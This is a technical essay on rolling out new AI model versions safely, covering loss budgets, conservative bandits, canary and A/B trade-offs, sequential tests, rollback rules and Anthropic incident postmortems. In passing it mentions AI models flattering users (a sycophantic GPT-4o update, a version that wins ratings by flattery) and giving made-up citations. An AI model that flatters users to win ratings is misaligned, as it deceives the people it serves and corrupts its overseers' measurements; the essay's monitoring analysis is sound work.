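In this method, a stage's cost is the total effect on the users who got the new version. The effect on each user is their outcome with the new version minus the outcome they would have had with the old one. A total of −300 means that these users had 300 fewer successes than they would have had with the old version. Their outcomes with the old version cannot be observed, so the method estimates them from the control group.

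The company chooses a budget B, which is negative, and a tolerance δ. The total effect must stay above B with probability at least 1 − δ. Each stage t then gets its own tolerance Δₜ, such that

(1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ

This works because the probability that the limit holds through every stage is the product of the probabilities that it holds through each stage, given that it held through the earlier ones. With δ at 1%, two equal stages get 0.501% each, and five get 0.201% each.

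Before each stage, the method updates its estimate of both versions' mean outcomes. It assumes that outcomes follow a normal distribution and starts with a normal prior for each mean. If the prior has mean a and variance v, and n results with variance s² add up to S, then the posterior has

variance = 1/(1/v + n/s²)

mean = variance × (a/v + S/s²)

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior and the data, and the data get more weight as n grows.

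Now let m be the number of users who will get the new version in the next stage. Let M be the number who have already had it, and let S be the sum of their outcomes. The posterior means are μ₁ for the new version and μ₀ for the old one, with variances v₁ and v₀, while individual outcomes have variances s₁² and s₀². After the next stage, the total effect has

mean: S + μ₁m − μ₀(M + m)

variance: v₁m² + s₁²m + v₀(M + m)² + s₀²(M + m)

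Let q be the point that a standard normal variable falls below with probability Δₜ, which is −2.33 for 1%. The stage is small enough if the mean is at least |q| standard deviations above the stage's budget b. Setting the two equal and squaring gives a quadratic equation, A₂m² + A₁m + A₀ = 0, with

A₂ = q²(v₁ + v₀) − (μ₁ − μ₀)²

A₁ = q²(s₁² + s₀² + 2v₀M) + 2(b − S + μ₀M)(μ₁ − μ₀)

A₀ = q²(v₀M² + s₀²M) − (b − S + μ₀M)²

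The algorithm takes the largest solution that satisfies the original condition. If sending half of the users to the new version would be safe, it sends half, and if no positive share is safe, it sends none. An engineer can do the calculation in a spreadsheet.

The stage budget b is usually the whole of B, but the company can hold some back for later so that an early fault doesn't use up the entire allowance. This is useful if engineers expect to improve the new version during the rollout, which *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* describes as a common practice.

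### A worked example

Suppose a company will accept a loss of at most 1,000 successes. Based on past releases, it expects the new model's effect on the success rate to be 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. There is then a 1% chance that the effect is worse than −2.33 × 0.10, or −0.233. With a tolerance of 1% for the stage, and ignoring the random variation in individual answers, the first stage can contain

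1,000 / 0.233 ≈ 4,300 requests

The full quadratic includes that variation and gives 16 requests fewer, so the uncertainty is almost entirely about how good the model is.

Suppose that after the stage the posterior has a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The model is probably slightly worse, but the company now knows much more about it. The 1% point is −0.01 − 2.33 × 0.02, or −0.0565, and 1,000/0.0565 is about 17,700 requests in total. The new model has already had 4,300, so it can receive about 13,400 more.

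These figures allow a 1% risk at each stage, as Uber's rule does, so the risk over both stages could reach almost 2%. If the company wants to keep the total risk to 1%, as Li and colleagues do, it can allow about 0.5% at each stage, which shrinks the stages to about 3,900 and 12,400.

The size of the second stage depends heavily on how many answers receive a score. A standard deviation of 0.02 requires about 770 scored answers from each version, or 18% of the first 4,300. If the company scored every answer and got the same mean, the standard deviation would be about 0.009 and the next stage could contain 29,000 requests. With one rating per 200 answers, it would have about 21 ratings for each version, the standard deviation would be 0.077, and the next stage would be limited to fewer than 1,000 requests.

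At that rating rate, the rollout would stall after about 6,000 requests even if the new model were identical to the old one. A service that handles a million requests a day would reach that point in under nine minutes. Exposure would use up the loss limit faster than the ratings reduced the uncertainty. To be useful for a large service with sparse ratings, this method therefore needs an automated grader or a higher limit.

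### Simulations and a LinkedIn rollout

In *Balance Risk and Reward*, the NeurIPS version of their paper, Li, Mao and Bojinov tested the method on simulated rollouts with ten stages of 500 users, a loss limit of 500 and a 5% tolerance. They gave the algorithm almost no prior information, so the quadratic allowed it to expose only 13 of the first 500 users.

In four sets of 5,000 runs, the new version made outcomes worse by an average of 1 per user. Losses exceeded the limit in 1.2% to 1.5% of runs, within the 5% allowed, even when outcomes could take only two values or included more extreme results than a normal distribution would. (The paper lists the effect as an improvement in two of the four sets, apparently a sign error, since losses would hardly ever exceed the limit if the new version improved outcomes.) In a fifth set, the new version's effect worsened by 1 at every stage, and losses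 exceeded the limit in 18.3% of runs.

Li and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, a bandit method that gives each option more traffic the more likely it is to be the best. The method did not account for the budget, and depending on one setting, it either started too aggressively or moved too slowly later.

For a more realistic test, the researchers simulated individual users from summary statistics of a six-stage rollout at LinkedIn, because the user data were private. With a 1% tolerance and a limit of 1,500, of which only 400 was available in the early stages, the algorithm's schedule roughly matched the one LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen by hand. This is weak evidence, partly because the researchers tried several settings. The new version was also at least as good as the old one in every stage, so the test doesn't show how the method would handle a bad release.

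The LinkedIn data show a problem with the method. In the fourth stage, the old version's average fell by 38%, from 0.375 to 0.232, and the new version's fell with it. If the new version had received 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% of users in the first four stages, most of its users would have come from the fourth, and it would have looked 23% worse than the old version in the pooled data.

Li and colleagues' formulas pool results in this way, so Simpson's paradox can make their estimates wrong. In this case, the error would have stopped a harmless release. If the fourth stage had been unusually good instead, the new version would have looked far better than it was, and the algorithm could have approved a dangerous increase. A company can prevent this by comparing the new version with an equal-sized control group in each stage, as Uber does.

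### A fixed limit or a growing one

The loss that the conservative constraint permits grows with traffic. In the running example, it stays below a fixed limit of 1,000 successes for the first 25,000 requests, which take 36 minutes at a million requests a day. Over a six-week life, it would reach 1.68 million successes.

Managers can discuss a fixed limit in concrete terms, such as 1,000 failed answers or $50,000 in refunds. The growing limit is better for a service that will keep testing new models indefinitely. Under both limits, gains offset losses, so a version that has produced 2,000 extra successes could then lose 3,000 before reaching a fixed limit of 1,000.

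Conservative UCB's guarantee holds for any new model, however bad, with probability at least 1 − δ. The risk-of-ruin guarantee is Bayesian, so it holds on average over models drawn from the prior. If the company released 100 models whose effects followed the prior, it should expect at most one to exceed the limit. But a model that is much worse than expected may be nearly certain to exceed it.

The company gets larger early stages in exchange. If it had to allow for a model that always fails, a limit of 1,000 lost successes would permit 1,250 requests in the first stage, because each request would lose 0.80 successes on average. Under the example's prior, such a model is practically impossible, since a success rate of zero is eight standard deviations below the mean, and the same limit permits 4,300 requests.

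### When the prior is wrong

If the new model always fails, those 4,300 requests lose 3,440 successes, more than three times the limit. If one release in 20 has a bug that lowers success by 30 percentage points, the first stage would lose about 1,290 successes whenever the bug was present, which also exceeds the limit. The real risk of ruin would then be at least 5% instead of 1%. A normal distribution describes software releases poorly if most are nearly harmless and a few are broken.

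Overconfidence is worse because it makes the first stage larger. With a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.10, the first stage could contain 43,000 requests, and a model that was five points worse would lose 2,150 successes. A more pessimistic prior provides some protection. In their tests, Zhao and colleagues centered their prior on a harmful effect. In the example, moving the prior mean from 0 to −0.05 reduces the first stage from 4,300 requests to about 3,500.

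Data correct a vague prior quickly. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.10 counts as much as only 32 scored answers from each version, so it hardly affects the second stage if the company scores hundreds of answers. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.01 counts as much as 3,200 answers from each version and can distort several stages.

More data don't help if the next stage differs from the previous ones. Li and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds approximately for outcomes that aren't normally distributed if, among other conditions, the effect doesn't worsen from stage to stage and outcomes don't become more variable than estimated. In the simulation where 18.3% of runs exceeded the limit, the effect did worsen between stages.

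The size of the stage can change a new model's effect. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) gives the example of a feature that helps people compete in a market. The first users gain an advantage, which shrinks as their competitors get the same feature. An AI agent that books scarce appointments could show the same pattern. A new model may also answer quickly at a 1% share and slow down at 50%, when its servers are busy.

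*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) suggests a check for a related problem, in which two recommendation algorithms learn from each other's data. Engineers should investigate if the average result across all users falls as the apparently better algorithm gets more traffic. The same check could work for AI models if the company accounts for normal day-to-day variation.

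Rare, severe harms still need a separate limit, as they do under the conservative constraint. Until such a harm occurs, it affects neither the estimated mean nor the estimated variance, so the formula may allow a much larger stage.

For ordinary failures, a company with a long record of similar releases can check how often the effects of those releases fell outside the prior's range. If it has no such record, or if the new model works in a new way, it should start with the worst-case 1,250 requests and use the results to set the size of the next stage.

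## What a canary, an A/B test and a conservative bandit each cost

Suppose a company's service handles a million requests a day and users rate 1% of the answers, twice the share in earlier examples. The old model succeeds on 80% of requests. The new one succeeds on either 70% or 84%, and the company doesn't know which. It can run a canary that gives the new model 5% of traffic or an A/B test that gives it 50%. Either way, it compares the new model's ratings with those from an equal share of traffic on the old model. Once the ratings are conclusive, the staff need a day to notice, agree on what to do and change the traffic.

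A common rule of thumb is that comparing two versions takes 16p(1 − p)/d² rated answers from each, where d is the difference between their success rates and p is the average of the two rates. With that many answers, a single check has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists and a 5% chance of reporting one if it doesn't.

### If the new model is worse

For a drop from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 300 rated answers from each version. To collect them, the new model has to serve 30,000 requests, and it fails on 3,000 more of them than the old model would have. This takes 14 hours if the new model gets 5% of traffic and under an hour and a half if it gets 50%, but the number of extra failures is the same.

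The difference arises in the day before anyone acts, when the new model causes another 5,000 failures at a 5% share and another 50,000 at 50%. A small share therefore limits harm mainly by reducing the number of failures before people react.

A one-day delay is short compared with some recent cases. OpenAI finished removing the flattering GPT-4o update about four days after its two-day rollout ended. Anthropic took between four days and nearly five weeks to reverse each of three harmful product changes in spring 2026, according to the dates in its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

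### If the new model is better

An improvement from 80% to 84% is harder to detect, and the formula gives 1,476 rated answers from each version. The canary takes three days to collect them and the A/B test takes seven hours. With either method, the staff need another day to act. Until they do, each request that the old model serves yields 0.04 fewer successes on average than the new model would. The canary leaves 95% of traffic on the old model for four days and forgoes about 150,000 successes, compared with about 26,000 for the A/B test.

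The table also includes switching everyone at once and comparing the new ratings with the old model's past ones:

| Method | Extra failures if the new model succeeds on 70% | Successes forgone if it succeeds on 84% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% canary | 8,000 | 150,000 |
| 50% A/B test | 53,000 | 26,000 |
| Everyone at once | 103,000 | 0 |

Compared with the A/B test, the canary avoids 45,000 failures if the new model is bad and gives up about 124,000 successes if it is good. With these numbers, the canary has the better expected outcome only if the chance that the model is bad exceeds 124/(124 + 45), or about 73%. A company that thinks a new model is that likely to be bad probably shouldn't release it at all.

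By the same arithmetic, switching everyone at once loses the fewest successful answers on average if the chance of the bad model is below 34%. Few companies would do this with a model they thought had a one-in-three chance of failing an extra tenth of all requests. Either companies are too cautious, or the count of successful answers leaves out something they care about.

### When an extra failure counts for more

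In this example, every forgone success is also a failed answer, but a failure the new model introduces can do more harm. Users who get a bad answer to a question the old model handled well lose something they relied on and may leave, while users waiting for a better model keep the service they had. The new model may also fail in worse ways, for instance by giving a made-up legal citation where the old one replied that it didn't know.

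If the company counts each extra failure as three forgone successes, the canary pays when the chance of the bad model exceeds 48%. The result also depends on how fast the company learns and reacts:

| Change to the example | Chance of the bad model above which the canary costs less than the A/B test |
|---|---|
| No change | 73% |
| An extra failure counts 3 times | 48% |
| An extra failure counts 10 times | 22% |
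| Staff react within an hour | 98% |
| Staff react after three days | 54% |
| An automated grader scores every answer | 30% |

If operators can react to a problem within an hour, limiting the new model to a small share of traffic prevents almost no additional harm. Scoring every answer makes a canary more attractive because it removes most of the canary's main drawback, slow learning.

The company could keep the canary at 5% only long enough to reveal the bad model, which takes 14 hours plus the day's delay, and then go to 50% without waiting for proof that the new model is better. This still causes 8,000 failures if the model is bad, but it forgoes only about 84,000 successes if the model is good. This plan beats starting at 50% when the chance of the bad model is above 56%, or above 30% if extra failures count three times. That is much closer to a plausible level of doubt about a model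 that has passed its offline tests.

### What the example leaves out

The company in the example knows that the new model is either much worse or clearly better. If the model might succeed on 79% of requests, the formula gives a required sample of about 26,000 rated answers from each version. The canary would need 52 days, longer than the six weeks that a model may stay in service, while the A/B test would need five days. With either method, finding this fault causes 26,000 extra failures before the delay, compared with 3,000 for the larger fault. Finding a smaller fault causes more failures because the required sample grows faster than the harm per request shrinks.

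The company would need even more ratings if several came from the same user. A single check would miss the fault about one time in five.

Requests may also change during the comparison, which is called drift. According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), researchers have given little formal attention to whether canary releases work for models under drift. A company may have trained the new version in response to the drift, on data the drift had already corrupted. Comparing it with an equal-sized control group shows which version does better today, but not whether the new one has learned a temporary pattern.

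Comparing success rates misses rare, severe harms. If the new model occasionally empties a user's bank account, the 50% test harms ten times as many people per day as the canary, but the success rate barely changes. A company may well choose a small share of traffic for this reason alone, although limiting what the model can do protects users better.

### Where the conservative bandit falls

With α at 0.05, a conservative bandit starts by sending the new model 5% of traffic, the same share as the canary, and raises that share as the evidence improves. The figures below use the same intervals as the earlier rollout table, allow a 1% chance that the guarantee fails, and assume that observed success rates equal the true ones.

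Suppose first that ratings arrive immediately and the algorithm acts on them without waiting for staff. The bad model causes 13,000 extra failures before the algorithm stops choosing it, about 16 hours after launch. The good model starts receiving all traffic in under four hours, and the service forgoes 3,600 successes. For the good model, this is far better than the canary or the A/B test.

Much of this advantage comes from removing the staff's delay rather than from adjusting the traffic shares. If a program ended the A/B test as soon as it had enough ratings, the test would lead to 3,000 extra failures with the bad model and 5,900 missed successes with the good one. This comparison favors the test because the test checks the data only once, while the bandit's intervals have to hold at every request. The test also violates the conservative constraint while it runs. With half of the traffic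 on a model that succeeds 70% of the time, overall success falls to 75%, below the required 76%.

Now suppose each rating arrives a day late. The bandit gives the new model 5% of the first day's traffic, then increases the share using the previous day's results. It has enough evidence to drop the bad model early on the third day, after sending it almost 450,000 requests.

| Method | Extra failures with the bad model | Successes forgone with the good model |
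|---|---|---|
| 5% canary, one-day delay | 8,000 | 150,000 |
| Conservative bandit, ratings one day late | 45,000 | 52,000 |
| 50% A/B test, one-day delay | 53,000 | 26,000 |
| Conservative bandit, immediate ratings | 13,000 | 3,600 |

With late ratings, the bandit's results fall between those of the canary and the A/B test for both models, and with the bad model it does nearly as much harm as the test. The bandit still meets its guarantee, because the constraint would have allowed about twice that loss by then. A company that measures success by whether users return the next day would therefore gain little from using the bandit.

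Such delays are among the practical difficulties that, according to *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (2024), keep most experiments from using adaptive methods at all.

### Estimates that come out too low

A company usually wants to know which model to use and how much better the new one is. The size of the improvement helps it decide whether a training method was worth the money and what to expect from the next version, but adaptive allocation makes that size harder to estimate.

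Suppose a model with a true success rate of 80% first gives ten answers, which are rated. If seven or fewer succeed, the algorithm drops the model. Otherwise, the model gives 90 more. The algorithm drops the model about a third of the time, and its recorded success rate in those cases averages 65%. In the other cases, the later answers dilute the lucky start, so the recorded rate averages about 81%. Over many such trials, the recorded rate averages 75.7%, more than four points too low, even though every rating is accurate.

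The bias is much smaller in an algorithm that keeps exploring. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) derives its size for UCB and similar methods. The bias matters most when two options are equally good, because luck then decides which one gets the traffic. For a standard version of UCB with a million ratings and two models that both succeed 80% of the time, the paper's formula gives a bias of about 4% of a standard error (the typical random error in the average), which a company could ignore. More exploration reduces the bias further but increases regret. The formula doesn't cover the conservative version, whose budget check also affects which model gets each request.

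Bandit allocation can distort significance tests more than averages. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (Li, Rafferty and colleagues, 2026) reports a case with Thompson sampling in which an ordinary test raised false alarms 10.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%. To correct this, they simulate the same algorithm many times on identical options and use the results to set the threshold for a significant difference.

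The correction restores the error rate but doesn't replace the missing data. To detect a difference of 20 percentage points between two options, an equal split needs about 200 observations. Thompson sampling can need about 2,000 because it soon stops collecting data on the weaker option, though it earns more reward along the way. A compromise that assigned 30% of participants at random and the rest by Thompson sampling did well in a simulation with six versions of an online lesson. It needed 1,338 participants, compared with 906 for an equal split and 4,186 for Thompson sampling alone, and its average score was between theirs.

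Conservative UCB also can't use the remedy that Fiez and colleagues apply to changing shares. That remedy divides each success by the probability that the request went to that version, which requires random assignment, as Wang and colleagues note. Conservative UCB chooses a version by fixed rules, so given the data so far the probability is always 0 or 1, and the remedy can't estimate what the other version would have done.

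The company could set aside a random sample from the start, with 5% of users on each version however the bandit assigns the rest. This gives a clean comparison, but the group on the worse version loses reward every day. In the example with the good model, keeping 5% of users on the old one means 2,000 fewer successes a day, or 84,000 over six weeks. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) proves a general form of this trade-off in a setting where one user's treatment can affect another's outcome. If the error in the estimated effect shrinks as fast as it would in a fixed experiment, regret must grow in proportion to time.

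Fiez and colleagues use a simpler design in their own experiments at Amazon. They split traffic equally among the remaining versions and drop one when a confidence interval that stays valid under repeated checks shows it is worse. With only two versions, this is a 50/50 A/B test that can stop early.

### Explaining the decision afterwards

Anyone can check a fixed schedule by comparing the planned traffic shares with the actual ones. If a customer asks why a conservative bandit raised the new model's share from 5% to 100%, the answer depends on every rating that had arrived by then. Because Conservative UCB follows fixed rules, engineers can reconstruct the decision if they logged each rating's arrival time and the exact version of the code. But the reconstruction only shows that the algorithm followed its rules, and a manager still has to judge whether the ratings deserved that much trust.

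Some commercial tools give an auditor less evidence. Amplitude's *Multi-armed bandit experiments* says that its bandit tool uses neither statistical significance nor a control variant. Amplitude recommends the tool when it doesn't matter why an option won, as with colors or advertisements. For an AI model the reason often matters, because a version can win by flattering people.

Bandit tools may also move users back and forth between models. *Autotune (Bandits)*, documentation from the testing software vendor Statsig, says that its bandits, unlike ordinary A/B tests, don't keep each user on one variant. A user who complains about a contradictory answer may have heard from both models, so the company running the rollout needs a log of which model wrote each reply.

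### What providers and laboratories say they do

Cloud companies mostly offer schedules that an operator sets by hand. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* lists a switch of all traffic at once, a two-step canary, a series of equal steps, and a rolling update that replaces servers in batches. AWS limits the canary to half of the new fleet's capacity. Alarms that the operator chose beforehand can stop any of these rollouts, but results that trip no alarm don't change the rollout's speed.

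Microsoft's *Perform safe rollout of new deployments for real-time inference* recommends testing the new model with no live traffic, then with copies of up to 50% of requests (shadow traffic), and then with 10% of live traffic. The operator switches all traffic to the new model when "fully satisfied", but Microsoft sets no statistical criterion for that decision. The meaning of "canary" varies between systems. In *TensorFlow-Serving* (2017), which describes software for running machine-learning models, a canary is a form of shadow traffic. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes offline checks, then shadow traffic, then a canary that takes a limited share of live requests. The new version gets all traffic if it meets its requirements for a set period at the canary's maximum share.

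Some products already use bandits to allocate traffic. AWS's *Dynamic A/B testing for machine learning models with Amazon SageMaker MLOps projects* describes a sample system that uses user feedback to shift requests toward the better model. TensorZero's *Bandits in your LLM Gateway* advertises an open-source gateway that does the same for prompts and language models, and ends the experiment when it has enough evidence to pick a winner. Statsig uses Thompson sampling, so a variant with a 60% chance of being the best gets 60% of the traffic. Two versions with no data would therefore each start with half. This maximizes reward well enough, but unlike a canary, it doesn't start the new model on a small share of traffic. If the current model succeeded 80% of the time and the new one always failed, overall success would at first fall to 40%.

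OpenAI announced in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) that it was buying Statsig, whose platform it already used to run A/B tests and switch features on and off. It didn't say that it used Statsig's bandits to release models. In the process OpenAI has described, a model goes through offline and safety checks and then a small A/B test, after which people decide whether to release it.

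OpenAI's public announcements describe stages by who gets access. According to 9to5Mac, ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans were due to get GPT-6 Astra in the days after its early release to selected organizations. In its October 26 release notes for GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI (2026) lists the subscription plans included and tells users that the model will reach their accounts as the rollout proceeds. Customers can't tell from such notices what share of requests the new model serves or what result would stop the release.

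In April 2026, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for any change that might make its models less capable. During a soak period, engineers watch a change before rolling it out further. Anthropic published no shares or thresholds either.

No AI laboratory appears to have said publicly that it uses a conservative bandit to roll out new model versions. The closest published design is the risk-of-ruin method, which Li and colleagues framed as a bandit problem with large batches and tested only in simulations. Laboratories may use something similar without announcing it. But they have less to gain from a conservative bandit in practice than in theory, because a laboratory that can detect a fault and roll back within an hour already avoids most of the harm that limiting the new model's traffic would prevent.

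## Monitoring, rollback and the next version

To roll back within an hour, a company has to notice the fault in that time. If it checks the results as often as possible with an ordinary statistical test, and stops the release as soon as the new version looks significantly worse, it will also stop many releases that have nothing wrong with them.

### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if an engineer runs it once, on a sample size fixed beforehand. Even if the two versions are equally good, the observed difference between them fluctuates as ratings arrive. An engineer who runs the test every hour has many chances to see the new version look bad, so the overall chance of a false alarm is higher than 5%.

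*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measured how often repeated checking produces a false alarm, using simulated surveys where nothing made any real difference. The researchers ran an ordinary test after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. In about 35% of 1,000 simulations, the test reported an effect at least once. The figure would have been near 100% if the 241 checks had been independent, but each check reuses most of the data from the one before. With enough checks, the false alarm rate of an ordinary test still approaches 100%, as it did in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023).

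One remedy is to plan a few checks and use a stricter threshold at each, but this works only up to a sample size chosen in advance. A sequential test's error rate stays valid however often engineers look and whenever they stop. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) proposed building such tests into the dashboards that companies already used, since people would watch those dashboards anyway. The confidence intervals in Conservative UCB already account for constant checking.

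### Uber's sequential test

Uber's rollout system uses the mixture sequential probability ratio test. The test calculates how many times more probable the data are if the versions differ than if they are equal. The size of the difference isn't known in advance, so the test averages over a normal distribution of possible differences, with mean zero and variance τ. It raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 20.

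If the versions are equal, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever holding $20, however long the game lasts. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole rollout. The differences that the test has not ruled out form an interval:

observed difference ± √( V(V + τ)/τ × [−2 ln a + ln((V + τ)/V)] )

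Here a is the permitted false alarm rate (not the permitted loss α), and V is the variance of the observed difference.

Suppose each version has 5,000 rated requests and succeeds about 80% of the time. A single rating then has a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, and V is 2 × 0.16/5,000 = 0.000064. Let τ be 0.0004, which corresponds to typical differences of two percentage points. With a at 5%, the part before the brackets is 0.0000742 and the part inside them is 7.97, so the interval extends 0.024 either way. The interval for a single planned check would extend 1.96 × √0.000064, or 0.016, either way. To narrow the sequential interval to the same width, the company would need about 12,200 ratings per version.

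In return, it can act on a serious fault long before the 5,000th rating. If the new version is 10 points behind, the interval excludes zero after about 600 ratings per version. An engineer who is mainly worried about large faults can choose a larger τ. With τ at 0.01, the same gap triggers the alarm after about 340 ratings, while the interval at 5,000 ratings widens only to 0.027.

The interval can also help decide whether to expand the rollout. In the running example, the company tolerates a drop of four points. After 5,000 ratings per version:

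| Observed difference | Interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −3 points | −5.4 to −0.6 | Roll back |
| −2 points | −4.4 to +0.4 | Hold the share and collect more ratings |
| −1 point | −3.4 to +1.4 | Expand |

A rule that expanded the rollout whenever there was no alarm would treat the last two rows the same way. Zhao and colleagues warn that the absence of an alarm doesn't prove a feature is sound, since the sample may be too small to reveal a problem.

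The 5% guarantee is strict only for normally distributed data. For successes and failures it is an approximation, good with thousands of ratings but doubtful with a few dozen. Late failures cause a different problem. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes a live canary test that gave half of the devices a new software version and watched for out-of-memory crashes. A slow memory leak takes time to cause a crash, so devices that have just joined the test look healthy. The paper's method accounts for late entry and late failure and still allows constant checks. A language model that deteriorates in long conversations would cause the same problem.

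### Ratings that are not independent

The calculation above treats the 5,000 ratings as independent. But one user tends to ask similar questions and judge every answer by the same standards, and an early mistake in a conversation can spoil later replies. For this reason, Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that statisticians should monitor whole interactions instead of isolated answers.

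In the earlier example, each user gave 20 ratings with a correlation of 0.1. This correlation makes V 2.9 times as large and widens the sequential interval from 0.024 to 0.044. An engineer who used the narrower interval would get false alarms more often than the test's stated rate.

Uber estimates the true variance with a method called the delete-a-group jackknife:

1. A hash function splits each version's users at random into R groups, keeping all of a user's ratings together.
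2. The system computes the version's average reward, x̄.
3. It leaves out one group at a time and computes the average of the rest, x̄₍ᵣ₎.
4. It estimates the variance of x̄ as (R − 1)/R × Σ(x̄₍ᵣ₎ − x̄)².

V is the sum of the two versions' variances. If ratings from the same user are similar, the groups differ more than they would with independent ratings, so leaving one group out changes the average more. With 5,000 ratings in 10 groups, leaving one out typically changes the average by 0.19 percentage points if the ratings are independent, and by 0.32 points in the example.

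Zhao and colleagues tested this with hourly checks on a week of real data, split at random into two samples that had received the same product. The jackknife kept the false alarm rate below 5%, with about the same ability to detect a real change as the uncorrected test. Two other corrections did equally well but required the company to store every event, whereas the jackknife needs only each group's totals. Ten groups still give a rough estimate of the standard error, typically off by about a quarter, and using 100 groups reduces that error to about 7%.

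### A rollback rule

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) offers a procedure for changes to a model's instructions. The company sends the change to 5–10% of traffic, watches speed, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and rolls back immediately if satisfaction declines. If the company followed this literally, it would roll back about half of all harmless changes, because a version exactly as good as the old one will score slightly lower about half the time. The rule needs a threshold for how large a decline triggers a rollback and how sure the company must be of that decline.

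It also has to settle some practical questions before the release starts. For the running example, a company might write:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What triggers a rollback? | The sequential interval lies wholly below zero, a guardrail metric crosses its limit, or no ratings arrive for six hours |
| Who may stop the release? | The monitoring software or any engineer on duty, without asking anyone |
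| Who may restart it? | The release manager, after someone has found the cause |
| How long may reversal take? | Ten minutes, measured in a rehearsal |
| Is the old version still running? | Yes, with enough servers for all traffic, until a week after full release |

The trigger for missing ratings comes from *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, in which the canary is rolled back if results don't arrive in time. Without this trigger, a logging failure could be mistaken for a sign that the model is healthy. Stopping should be easier than restarting because a mistaken stop only delays the rollout.

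The speed of a rollback matters most once the new version has all the traffic. At a million requests a day, a model that succeeds 70% of the time instead of 80% produces 100,000 extra failures a day. Switching everyone back five minutes after the decision to roll back adds about 350 failures. Moving traffic back steadily over 24 hours, about as long as OpenAI took with GPT-4o, adds 50,000. The faster switch requires spare servers already running the old model. Neither method can recall an email that an agent has already sent.

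### August and September 2025: a fault that grew

A rollback rule depends on engineers knowing which change to reverse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a month when the company's engineers did not know which one to reverse.

On August 5, Anthropic's system began misrouting about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming million-token context window. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

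Two more faults appeared while this one was growing. A configuration error on August 25 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. New code for choosing each next token, deployed at about the same time, triggered a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the company's chips. Engineers had removed a workaround that had been masking this bug because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

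Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and spot checks, and deployed changes to small canary groups first. The evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change, because the company had no clear way to match reports to recent changes.

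The overall average was the wrong place to look for the fault. Suppose misrouted requests succeeded 60% of the time instead of 80% (Anthropic published no such figure). With 0.8% of requests misrouted, as at the start, overall success would fall by 0.16 percentage points. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting that drop would take about a million ratings from before the fault and a million from after it. With 16% misrouted, the drop would be 3.2 points, and detecting it would take 2,500 ratings from each period. But if the log recorded which kind of server handled each request, comparing the two kinds would take only 84 ratings from each, even at the start.

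The dates also show which change caused the fault and which made it noticeable. Undoing the August 29 change would probably have prevented most of the harm, but 0.8% of requests would still have gone to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a routing fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out on September 18, when it reached customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud. For the compiler bug, the company reversed the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, even though engineers couldn't reproduce the fault there. That was sensible, because a company can roll back on suspicion and look for proof afterwards.

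Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation on its production systems, and better tools for investigating complaints. A software engineer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) thought this relied too much on evaluations and asked why there seemed to be no unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. The criticism is fair for the compiler bug, but unit tests would have helped less with the routing fault, where each server may have done what its code required.

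### March and April 2026: changes to Claude Code

The next case involved the product around the model. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Users who kept the default |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
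| Instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 | April 20 | Users of several models, including the new Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort because long periods of thinking made the program appear frozen. This was a deliberate trade, since its tests had found that lower effort reduced intelligence slightly and made waits much shorter, but users disliked it. The deletion of old reasoning was a bug. Claude Code was supposed to clear the reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour, but instead cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices.

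The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and the instruction to write less took effect six days after the second one ended. Users saw what looked like one long decline with inconsistent symptoms. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble telling the reports from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from engineers, who took more than a week to find its cause.

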